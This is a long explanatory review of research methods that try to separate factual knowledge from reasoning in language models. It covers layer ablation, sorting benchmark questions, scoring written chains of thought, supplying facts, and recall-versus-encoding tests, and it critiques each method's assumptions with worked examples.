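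Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think that causal tracing shows where a network carries factual information. But a successful edit in a low layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there before the edit. Both papers used short factual prompts and very old models, so neither can establish where a current model stores its knowledge.

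### Removing layers

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, disabled one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting its weights to zero. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 60–80% when they disabled layer 23 in Qwen or certain middle layers in Llama. The same layers were critical before and after various kinds of further training, including training for reasoning. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no single layer was critical. The lowest layers were an exception, because the models could not write coherent text without them.

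This supports at most half of the layer claim. Layer 23 is high up in Qwen, but Llama's critical layers are near the middle, and recall did not depend on any particular lower layer. Answer length may also explain part of the contrast. If disabling a layer caused a fatal mistake in one token out of 100, it would spoil about 10% of ten-token answers but 87% of 200-token ones. But length can't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than its neighbours.

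These layers may contribute something narrower than reasoning. In one example, Qwen still planned the right steps with layer 23 disabled but got the arithmetic wrong. The problem asked how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Qwen found the right rate, 0.4 pages a minute, but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and gave a final answer of 30 hours instead of 5.

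The scoring method can also change which layers appear important. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU. When answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, only removing the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and higher layers also hurt performance substantially, even though the questions required the same knowledge. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge is concentrated in shallow layers and reasoning depends on deeper ones. Their main evidence compares knowledge and retrieval tests scored by probabilities with GSM8K problems that the models solved in writing, so the type of task and the scoring method vary together.

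*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports the kind of result that would best support a separation. Disabling the parts of Qwen2.5 7B that the paper links to recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the parts it links to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random parts lowered each by 2%. But the tests used only 30 questions of each kind, so the main effects amount to four or five questions. The paper describes early layers as serving recall and deep layers as serving reasoning, yet in its own tests the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that consistently favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

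Researchers have linked reasoning to widely different layers across models, and even across experiments on the same model. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) adds two more cases, based on the effect of disabling individual attention heads.

| Source | Model | Layers linked to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 23 |
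| Nepal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 and 18 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 6, 23 and 35, among others |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Lower and middle |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 1, 2 and 18 |
| *Pruning via Causal Attribution* | Llama 3 | 11–14, among others |
| *Pruning via Causal Attribution* | Mistral | 0–5 |

Differences in tests and methods explain some of this variation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) used the same method throughout, removing single layers and testing mathematics, programming and summarising, but the layers whose removal caused the sharpest drops still varied with the model family and the task. Written mathematics often depends heavily on some middle or high layers, but this doesn't show that the lower layers store knowledge.

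Knowledge and reasoning could also rely on different neurons within the same layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning relied on largely different neurons, often in the same layers. Disabling the neurons most important for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. Factual recall was not one of the four domains, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also relies on separate neurons.

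Tests of parts smaller than a layer, such as attention heads, need more careful controls. In a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared disabling a supposedly important attention head with disabling each of three random heads from early layers. Disabling two of the random heads made almost no difference, but disabling the third lowered the score by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion about the chosen head. It recommends comparing it with 10 to 20 random heads in each group of layers and checking whether the damaged model can still answer in the required format.

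## Other ways to draw the line

Neither the gain from a chain of thought nor the layers of a network separate knowledge cleanly from reasoning. Researchers have also tried to separate the two by sorting test questions, scoring the steps of written solutions, training models to label their own steps, and supplying the facts a question requires.

### Sorting the questions

The simplest alternative is to sort questions by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning, then compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 12,609 questions from 11 medical benchmarks. One of the knowledge-heavy questions asks which element causes blind staggers, a kind of livestock poisoning. A reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic with contracted pupils who became short of breath while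 repairing a neighbour's tractor, and asks for the best treatment. This second question also tests knowledge, because answering it requires knowing the antidote as well as inferring that the man has probably absorbed a pesticide.

To do the sorting, they trained PubMedBERT, a small medical language model, on MedXpertQA, a benchmark whose questions experts had already labelled. On 100 test questions, the classifier agreed with those labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert who relabelled the same questions agreed 79% of the time. The classifier therefore did about as well as a person, but people disagree on about one question in five. Sorting by word count alone gave 72% agreement, because reasoning questions tend to be longer.

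The classifier labelled 32.8% of the questions reasoning-heavy, and the share ranged from 3.8% of the medical questions in GPQA to 97.7% of those in MedBullets. The overall figure is uncertain because the classifier makes mistakes. Half of the 100 test questions were reasoning-heavy and half were not. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind, the true share $p$ satisfies $0.81p + 0.19(1-p) = 0.328$, so it is about 22%. In a second check, an expert reviewed 100 questions from other benchmarks, half of them labelled reasoning-heavy, and agreed with 85% of the labels. If 15% of the questions given each label are mislabelled, the true share is about 38%.

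Both general-purpose and medical models scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones, which Thapa and colleagues take as a sign of weaker reasoning. But the two sets of questions come from different mixes of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, one of the hardest, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 37.5% of MedXpertQA's knowledge-heavy questions right, compared with 93.2% of MedQA's. The last column below estimates how each model would have scored on the reasoning-heavy questions if it had done as well on them as on the knowledge-heavy questions from the same benchmark.

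| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Reasoning-heavy, expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 68.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.7% | 58.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 62.7% |

The mix of benchmarks accounts for more than 60% of the gap in all four models, and for nearly all of it in QwQ. These estimates could be off by a few points, because MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions in each of its two formats. Even so, most of the apparent weakness in reasoning may come from the difficulty of MedXpertQA.

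Training on one group of questions also improved accuracy on the other. Thapa and colleagues took a Llama model already trained on medical solutions and used reinforcement learning to train it further on hard reasoning questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.6% on knowledge-heavy questions and from 47.1% to 49.0% on reasoning-heavy ones. Training on hard knowledge questions instead raised accuracy almost as much, to 62.7% and 48.7%. If the labels marked two separate abilities, one would expect a larger difference between the two kinds of training.

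Wang and colleagues sorted whole benchmarks, rather than single questions, into a knowledge group and a reasoning group. They define retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving information through operations such as inference, calculation or comparison. They describe the groups as tendencies rather than strict categories, and some assignments are debatable. QASC, which contains school science questions that require combining facts, is in the knowledge group. PubMedQA, which asks yes/no questions about medical research, is in the reasoning group, although Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled 95.8% of it knowledge-heavy. The right label may depend on the prompt, because each PubMedQA question comes with the abstract of a research paper, and a model can work out the answer from the abstract but has to know it if shown only the question.

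The two studies also differ on what a chain of thought improves. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it mainly raised reasoning scores, by a median of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 for knowledge scores. But when Thapa and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to think step by step, its accuracy rose more on knowledge-heavy questions (8.5 points) than on reasoning-heavy ones (4.7 points).

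Mathematics probably explains much of the disagreement. It accounts for 8 of the 20 results that Wang and colleagues average into their reasoning score, while medical exams contain little mathematics. The average also gives every result the same weight, so 30 problems from one year of the AIME count as much as the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A different choice of benchmarks could have produced a different effect for "reasoning".

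### Removing the right option

Picking the right option doesn't prove that a model could have produced the answer itself. Wang and colleagues tested this with six models on MathQA and SciQ, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. In one version, they replaced the right option with "none of the above", which became the right answer. In the other, they kept the right option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option.

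Replacing the right option lowered accuracy by a median of 34.6 points, and the drop was statistically significant in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Adding a wrong option lowered accuracy by a median of 1.2 points, and the change was significant in only three combinations. Wang and colleagues infer that the models depend heavily on seeing the right answer among the choices. On MathQA, a chain of thought reduced this dependence in some models, notably Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, but Llama 3.1 still lost much of its accuracy. On SciQ, a chain of thought helped only partly.

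This is good evidence against treating multiple-choice accuracy as a pure measure of either ability, but it doesn't show what the models lack. On SciQ, a model may be able to pick out a correct answer that it can't produce without options. It may also just be biased against choosing "none of the above". A model that never chose it would get every question wrong in the first version and lose nothing in the second, which is an extreme form of the pattern that Wang and colleagues found. Asking the same questions without options would help to tell these explanations apart, since a model that only had this bias would still give the right answer.

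### Scoring the written steps

An evaluator can also grade a chain of thought directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, had GPT-4o divide each chain into steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ and then calculated two scores. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with medical textbooks:

$$\text{KI} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

GPT-4o turns the medical claim in a step into a search query and compares the step with the passages the search returns. $c_i$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

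The second score, Information Gain, measures how far the steps advance towards the right answer. An untrained Qwen2.5 7B model reads the question $Q$ and the first $i$ steps, and calculates the probability of the right answer $A^*$, which is $N$ tokens long:

$$P_i = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(A^*_j \mid Q, s_{1:i})$$

Wu and colleagues convert this probability into perplexity, which is 1 if the model is certain of the right answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so a probability of 25% gives 4 and a probability of 80% gives 1.25. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

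$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The last expression, which is not in the paper, follows because every perplexity between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. A chain's score therefore depends only on the perplexity before the first step, the perplexity after the last step, and the number of steps. If a chain lowers perplexity from 4 to 1.25 in five steps, its Information Gain is 0.55. If GPT-4o had divided the same text into ten steps, the Information Gain would be 0.275.

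This affects one of the paper's main findings. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, raised accuracy but lowered Information Gain by 38.9% on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that it often harms the quality of reasoning. But chains that began and ended at the same perplexities as before would show the same drop if they had 64% more steps. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to redundant steps, but a chain with redundant steps can still contain sound reasoning.

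Measuring in perplexity causes another problem. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives the textbook definition of information gain, which is a reduction in entropy:

$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Entropy uses the logarithms of probabilities, so doubling the probability of the right answer counts the same whatever the starting probability. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% lowers perplexity by 50, while raising it from 50% to 100% lowers perplexity by only 1. Benchmarks whose right answers start very unlikely can therefore dominate an average of perplexity gains. For the most accurate model in the main medical comparison, MedMCQA supplies 79% of the total over five benchmarks.

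The Knowledge Index distinguished the models better than Information Gain did. Wu and colleagues gave the same medical training to Qwen2.5 7B and to a version of it that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, mostly about mathematics and code. The ordinary model reached an average accuracy of 60.0% and the other 31.5%. Their Information Gain was almost the same (2.35 and 2.31), but their Knowledge Index differed more (64.2 and 54.3). On PubMedQA, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index (0.897) than with Information Gain (0.465). These correlations are rough because they come from variants of only two related models.

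The Knowledge Index can't detect when a model omits a fact it needed. In one example, a model recommended the drug fluorometholone. Every medical statement in its chain was correct, but it never considered ketotifen, which has fewer side effects and was the right answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) addresses this by measuring precision, the share of the knowledge in the steps that is correct, and recall, the share of the required knowledge that the steps contain. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision was 99.3% and recall was 92.5% in chains that led to right answers. In chains that led to wrong answers, precision was 84.7% and recall was 82.9%, so most of the required knowledge was present even then. Neither method can show whether the model used the steps it wrote.

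### Training a model to label its steps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to begin each step with special markers that label it as memory or reasoning. To create the training data, they gave GPT-4o questions with their correct answers and had it plan each solution and label the steps. A second copy of GPT-4o supplied the facts for the memory steps. One question was whether mixed martial arts come entirely from the games in the Roman Colosseum. Its solution has three memory steps, about the sport, the games and the modern rules, followed by two reasoning steps that compare them and conclude that the answer is no.

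The trained models did much better than the same models with a chain-of-thought prompt. Jin and colleagues argue that this wasn't merely because they had learned from GPT-4o, but their own controls suggest that most of it was. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of common sense and a test of resistance to popular misconceptions:

| Condition | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
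| Chain-of-thought prompt, no training | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Trained on the solutions, no markers | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Trained with randomly assigned markers | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| Trained with the proper markers | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The solutions alone account for 7.7 of the 11.7 points gained on CommonsenseQA and 32 of the 36 gained on TruthfulQA. Even random markers helped a little, perhaps because they gave the model extra tokens to compute with, as filler does. Correctly distinguishing memory from reasoning added another 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.6 on TruthfulQA.

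The labels aren't accurate enough to locate errors reliably. GPT-4o-mini classified 89–94% of the memory steps as containing factual knowledge, depending on the benchmark, but only 71–78% of the reasoning steps as containing reasoning. When asked whether water can be turned into wine, one trained model labeled a step as reasoning and then wrote that, in Christian tradition, Jesus did this at a wedding. That is knowledge, so if the model had got it wrong, anyone relying on the labels would have attributed the error to reasoning.

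Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each wrong answer as an error of memory or of reasoning. It attributed 98.3% of the errors to reasoning on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, and 78–79% on the other two benchmarks. One of these errors was on a question about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, to which the right answer is a bank. Jin and colleagues write that the model's knowledge was accurate but that it missed a nuance while reasoning. One could just as well say that it failed to recall that banks use revolving doors for security.

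Wang and colleagues object more broadly that this kind of training changes how a model arrives at its answers. The markers may describe the trained model well but reveal little about the original one.

### Supplying the facts

If a model fails for lack of knowledge, giving it the knowledge should help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) test this with a method called KRUX in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They have a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, extract the general facts from its own chain of thought for a question, leaving out anything specific to the question. They then give a weaker model the question, preceded by these facts. Improvement suggests that the weaker model lacked knowledge, and remaining errors suggest a limit to its reasoning.

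On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, two small models scored:

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added facts | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Facts from the model's own chain | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Facts from R1's chain | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained to reason, no R1 facts | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained to reason, facts from R1's chain | 54.5% | 54.7% |

The training consisted of imitating R1's chains on mathematics and science problems. Adding R1's facts helped the untrained models more than this training did, and doing both helped most.

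Adding the facts raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 11.9 points, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may not be failures of reasoning. R1 may have got the question wrong itself or used a fact without stating it, which would leave the weaker model without information it needed.

The weaker model may improve even if it wasn't missing any knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may already hold the facts but fail to retrieve them. Choosing the relevant facts is also part of solving a problem, and R1 has done that for the weaker model. A list of four facts about one chemical reaction indicates which reaction is relevant, even if it doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers checked the facts from 300 chains and found none that leaked any part of the answer, but this doesn't rule out hints about the method.

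To test whether training in reasoning improves recall, one study compared ordinary models with versions trained only on mathematics. It extracted facts from the chains of reasoning that the mathematics-trained models wrote for science questions, then quizzed both versions on those facts. On the facts from GPQA, the ordinary Qwen model got 72.3% right and its mathematics-trained version got 73.0%. On the facts from MMLU-Pro, they got 82.5% and 81.5%. The mathematics training had therefore added little or no knowledge of these facts. Yet the ordinary Qwen model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the trained version's chains, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own.

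The trained model was evidently better at bringing up useful facts that both versions mostly knew. Li and colleagues call this better recall of knowledge, but it could also be better judgement about which facts matter, which many people would call reasoning. Supplying the model with facts can't distinguish the two, because the supplied facts have already been selected for relevance.

The same study also used a form of the fast/slow comparison to find questions that demand reasoning. From ten scientific benchmarks, it kept the 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with much more. Human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers in a sample to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. That supports the selection, but the reviewers could judge only from what the models wrote. A model that thinks longer may also recall more or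 guess better.

### One error, several diagnoses

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much the diagnosis of a model's error depends on the method. The question describes a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy, and answering it requires knowing how the responsible drug works. Cisplatin and carboplatin can both damage hearing, and both work by cross-linking DNA. A version of Qwen2.5 7B correctly identified chemotherapy as the cause and chose carboplatin as the drug, but it then wrote that carboplatin works by generating free radicals, which led it to the wrong answer.

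A classifier like that of Thapa and colleagues would probably label the question reasoning-heavy, because it describes a patient and takes several steps to solve. The error would then count against the model's reasoning. Step scoring counts it against the model's knowledge instead, because the claim about free radicals contradicts the textbooks and lowers the Knowledge Index. With marked steps, the classification of the error could depend on whether the model made the claim in a memory step or in passing while reasoning about the options.

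If an evaluator told the model that carboplatin cross-links DNA, the model would presumably answer correctly, and the error would count as a lack of knowledge. The fast/slow split could classify the error either way, depending on the model's fast answer. If the fast answer was right, the chain of thought changed it to a wrong one, and the error would lower the score for reasoning adjustment. If the fast answer was also wrong, the error would lower the score for knowledge retrieval and leave the reasoning gain unchanged.

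None of these methods shows whether the model had stored the right fact about carboplatin, which would take separate questions about that fact. They differ because each changes or examines something else:

| Method | What it varies | What it assumes | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow answers | Whether the model writes a chain of thought | Fast answers are pure retrieval, and the chain adds only reasoning | The net effect of written reasoning on accuracy |
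| Sorted questions | The type of question | Each question mainly tests one ability, and the groups are otherwise equally hard | Types of question on which a model does badly |
| "None of the above" | The answer options | The model will choose this option when the others are wrong | Dependence on seeing the right answer |
| Scored steps | Nothing, because it grades the chain as written | The written steps reflect how the model reached its answer | False statements, and chains that bring the answer no closer |
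| Marked steps | The model's training | Every step is either memory or reasoning, and the model labels it correctly | The kind of step in which an error appears |
| Supplied facts | The knowledge in the prompt | The facts are sufficient and don't hint at the method | Errors that the right facts would prevent |

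## Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A language model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country should answer Copenhagen, but it can go wrong in at least five ways. Its weights may lack a fact, such as the link between Hamlet and Denmark. It may have stored both of the facts it needs but fail to recall one. It may recall both and misuse them, for example by stopping after the first step. It may reach Copenhagen in its chain of thought and then answer Elsinore, where the play takes place. Finally, it may misread the question or give the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects. If the model answers "Denmark", any of the five could be the reason.

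On some tests, misreading is the most common of these. *SciTaRC* (2026) contains questions about tables in scientific papers. It examines 98 wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave after thinking, and attributes 73% to misunderstanding the question or the table, 17% to calculation, 7% to picking the wrong cells and 3% to losing track of an intermediate result. It counts only the earliest fatal mistake in each answer, which favours misreading because reading comes first.

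Thinking can also change how well a model follows the answer format. In *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, three commercial models followed the required format less often when they thought first, while five open-weight models followed it more often. Sometimes the question is defective. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset, and in another a typo garbles the correct option. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so the number of defective ones is unknown.

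Losing a right answer seems to be rarer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking, and distinguishes it from verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps writing but doesn't lose its right answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measured how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost a right answer, using eight chains of thought for each of 367 mathematics problems. In 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4%), the model had the right answer at an early checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. Both answers came from the same chain, so these cases are better evidence of a real loss than a comparison of separate fast and slow runs.

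### What the four outcomes leave open

The fast/slow split gives each question one of four outcomes. The table shows which sources of error are possible for each outcome, assuming the evaluator forced the model to give its fast answer without written reasoning. "Luck" covers guesses and shortcuts.

| Source of error | Right fast, right slow | Right fast, wrong slow | Wrong fast, right slow | Wrong fast, wrong slow |
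|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Only with luck in both runs | Only with luck in the fast run | Only if the model inferred the answer or had luck in the slow run | Possible |
| Stored fact not recalled | Only with luck | Possible in the slow run | Possible in the fast run | Possible |
| Recalled fact unused or misused | Only with luck | Possible in the slow run | Possible in the fast run | Possible |
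| Right answer lost while thinking | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Question or format misread | Only with luck | Possible in the slow run | Possible in the fast run | Possible |

Two right answers don't guarantee that the model had the facts. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked where the president's spouse was born. The model might think of a former president and still be right because the two presidents' spouses come from the same place. On the paper's questions about recent facts, Llama 3.2 11B gave the right answer 32.6% of the time, but it gave the right answer with every required fact in its reasoning only 12.5% of the time.

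If a model answers correctly only when it has time to think, it probably already had the necessary facts, since thinking can't add any to its weights. If it is correct only when it answers quickly, it may have known the answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one, although a lucky guess that didn't repeat would produce the same result.

When both answers are wrong, any of the five sources could be responsible, without assuming that luck played a part. The two runs may also have failed for different reasons. For example, the model may have been unable to recall a fact in the fast run, while in the slow run it may have recalled the fact, worked out the answer and then abandoned that answer.

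This outcome also most needs explaining. In the main results of Yang and colleagues, between 65% and 74% of each model's wrong slow answers were to questions it had also got wrong fast. Yang and colleagues attribute errors in subjects such as history to insufficient knowledge, but two wrong answers aren't enough to distinguish a missing fact from the other four sources.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

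Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each, to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to recall. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. Both give the model the article's text up to Paterson's name. One leaves the model to continue the text, and the other asks for the bassist's name. Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two go in the reverse direction and ask for the band. Each pair has one question in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

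Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Let $g(q)$ be the share of right answers to question $q$, leaving out the few that the grader couldn't classify as right or wrong. If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding questions about a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of four recall questions, the definitions are:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

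The symbol ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every". A model has encoded a fact if it usually succeeds on either encoding question, but it knows the fact only if it usually succeeds on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without letting the model think, because it might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

These definitions produce five profiles. In direct recall, the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, the model has encoded the fact but knows it only when it thinks. In a recall failure, the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it in either mode. In an encoding failure, the model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it. In inference without encoding, the fact fails the encoding test, but the model knows it when it thinks. The table shows the share of facts with each profile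 for six of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
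| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Even the strongest models failed to recall many encoded facts directly. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than half of the facts it had missed (14.9 of 25.8 percentage points).

When a model gets a fact wrong both when answering fast and when answering slowly, the cause can be either kind of failure, and the mix differs greatly between models. For Gemini 3 Pro, 87% of these facts were recall failures. For Gemma 3 4B, 66% were encoding failures. Two wrong answers therefore usually indicate missing knowledge in Gemma 3 4B, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually has the knowledge but fails to recall it.

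The profiles don't record when thinking turns a right answer into a wrong one, because a fact counts as directly recalled even if the model gets it wrong after thinking. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that thinking makes models fail on some facts they otherwise know.

### Guessing, and "some" against "all"

A passage of about a hundred words might let a model guess a fact it never stored, so some apparent recall failures would really be missing facts. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage and had Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts that it judged hard to guess and that allowed only one completion. Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages and passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away.

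But a model that knows more about a subject can also make better guesses about it, so a tiny model's low score doesn't show how well a larger model can guess. Facts too recent for a model to have stored would be a better check. For example, the benchmark includes the fact that a fossil called Apex went on loan to the American Museum of Natural History in December 2024. Calderon and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini, whose training data end in June 2024 according to Feng and colleagues. The share of such facts that it appeared to have encoded would show how often it can guess from the passage.

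Guessing from the passage can't explain the facts that a model recalled with thinking, because the model then answered all four questions without the passage. It could still explain some recall failures, which are the facts that matter for explaining two wrong answers. If Gemini 3 Pro had guessed 5% of all the facts from their passages and never recalled them without the passages, nearly half of its recall failures would actually be encoding failures.

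The definitions raise another problem, since one success out of two is easier to achieve than four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question about any fact, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but to know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even though no type of question was harder than another. GPT-5's figures, 95% and 62%, are close to these.

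Two of the paper's robustness checks don't fully answer this. Calderon and colleagues tried other pass marks, up to 0.99, and found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts and that more than 10% of facts still required thinking. A higher pass mark makes each question harder to pass but keeps the contrast between "some" and "all". They also ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings and found no significant differences. But a model could have the same average score on both wordings and still fail on different facts with each.

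GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. With direct questions alone, the share of encoded facts it failed to recall would have been 17% instead of 35%. The requirement to pass all four questions therefore accounts for about half of this model's recall failures. For a benchmark that asks each question once and in the usual direction, 17% is the better guide.

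### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has every fact it needs. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten kinds of comparison, including city populations and building heights, and asked about each pair in 12 ways, with the two names in both orders. Separately, they asked the models for the figures, such as each river's length.

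The models would have been right substantially more often if they had simply compared their own figures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave better figures than some much larger models but did worse at the comparisons, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors.

The models relied partly on superficial cues, most strongly the order of the names. On a set of pairs balanced to separate the cues, Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. Models also tended to choose the more famous item, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on these cues predicted their choices better than their own figures did.

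Thinking raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5–9 points. The fast/slow split would count the remaining fast errors as a lack of knowledge, even where the model could state both figures correctly. But the models stated the figures in answer to a different prompt, so the experiment doesn't quite show that they recalled the figures during the comparison and then ignored them. They may have failed to recall them during the comparison, which would look the same from the outside as failing to use them.

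Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating misuse by examining the written reasoning. They collected 1,500 questions about recent facts, programming and mathematics that require an average of about four facts each. They asked the model about each fact separately, ten times, and counted the fact as known if the right answer was the most frequent one. Then they gave the model the facts it didn't know and asked the full question.

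Putting the required facts in the prompt raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on the questions about recent facts from 4.5% to 83.6%, counting only right answers whose reasoning included every required fact. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%. Missing facts were evidently the main obstacle for Qwen3, while Llama usually failed even with the facts supplied.

The researchers also traced where each chain of reasoning first left out a required fact. Averaged over the models, 8–15% of facts were the first to be left out, depending on the subject. These included both facts the model had already learned and facts it had just been given. Omissions of learned facts are better evidence of a failure to use knowledge, because a supplied fact often contradicts the model's training, such as on who the British prime minister is, and the model may repeat its old answer.

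Including every required fact didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In programming, the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini covered all the required facts for 77.0% of the problems, but for only 40.6% of the problems did it both cover them and produce a working program. Almost half of the attempts that had all the facts therefore failed. Missing knowledge of those facts can't be the reason, though some programs may have failed over details that weren't on the list of required facts.

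### One question through five tests

The Hamlet question comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. Each model recalled at least 19 of the 20 first facts and all 20 second facts, but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. When wrong, the models typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Suppose a model gives this answer both fast and slow, and an evaluator wants to know why.

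The evaluator can force an answer by starting the reply with "The capital city is" and stopping the model a few words later. If the model now completes the sentence with "Copenhagen", it almost certainly has both facts and can combine them without written reasoning. The original error was probably a misreading, because the opening words make clear that the answer should be a city. If the model still gives "Denmark", a misreading becomes less likely, and written reasoning can't have caused this error. A neutral opening, such as an empty answer box, would rule out the effect of written reasoning but not a misreading.

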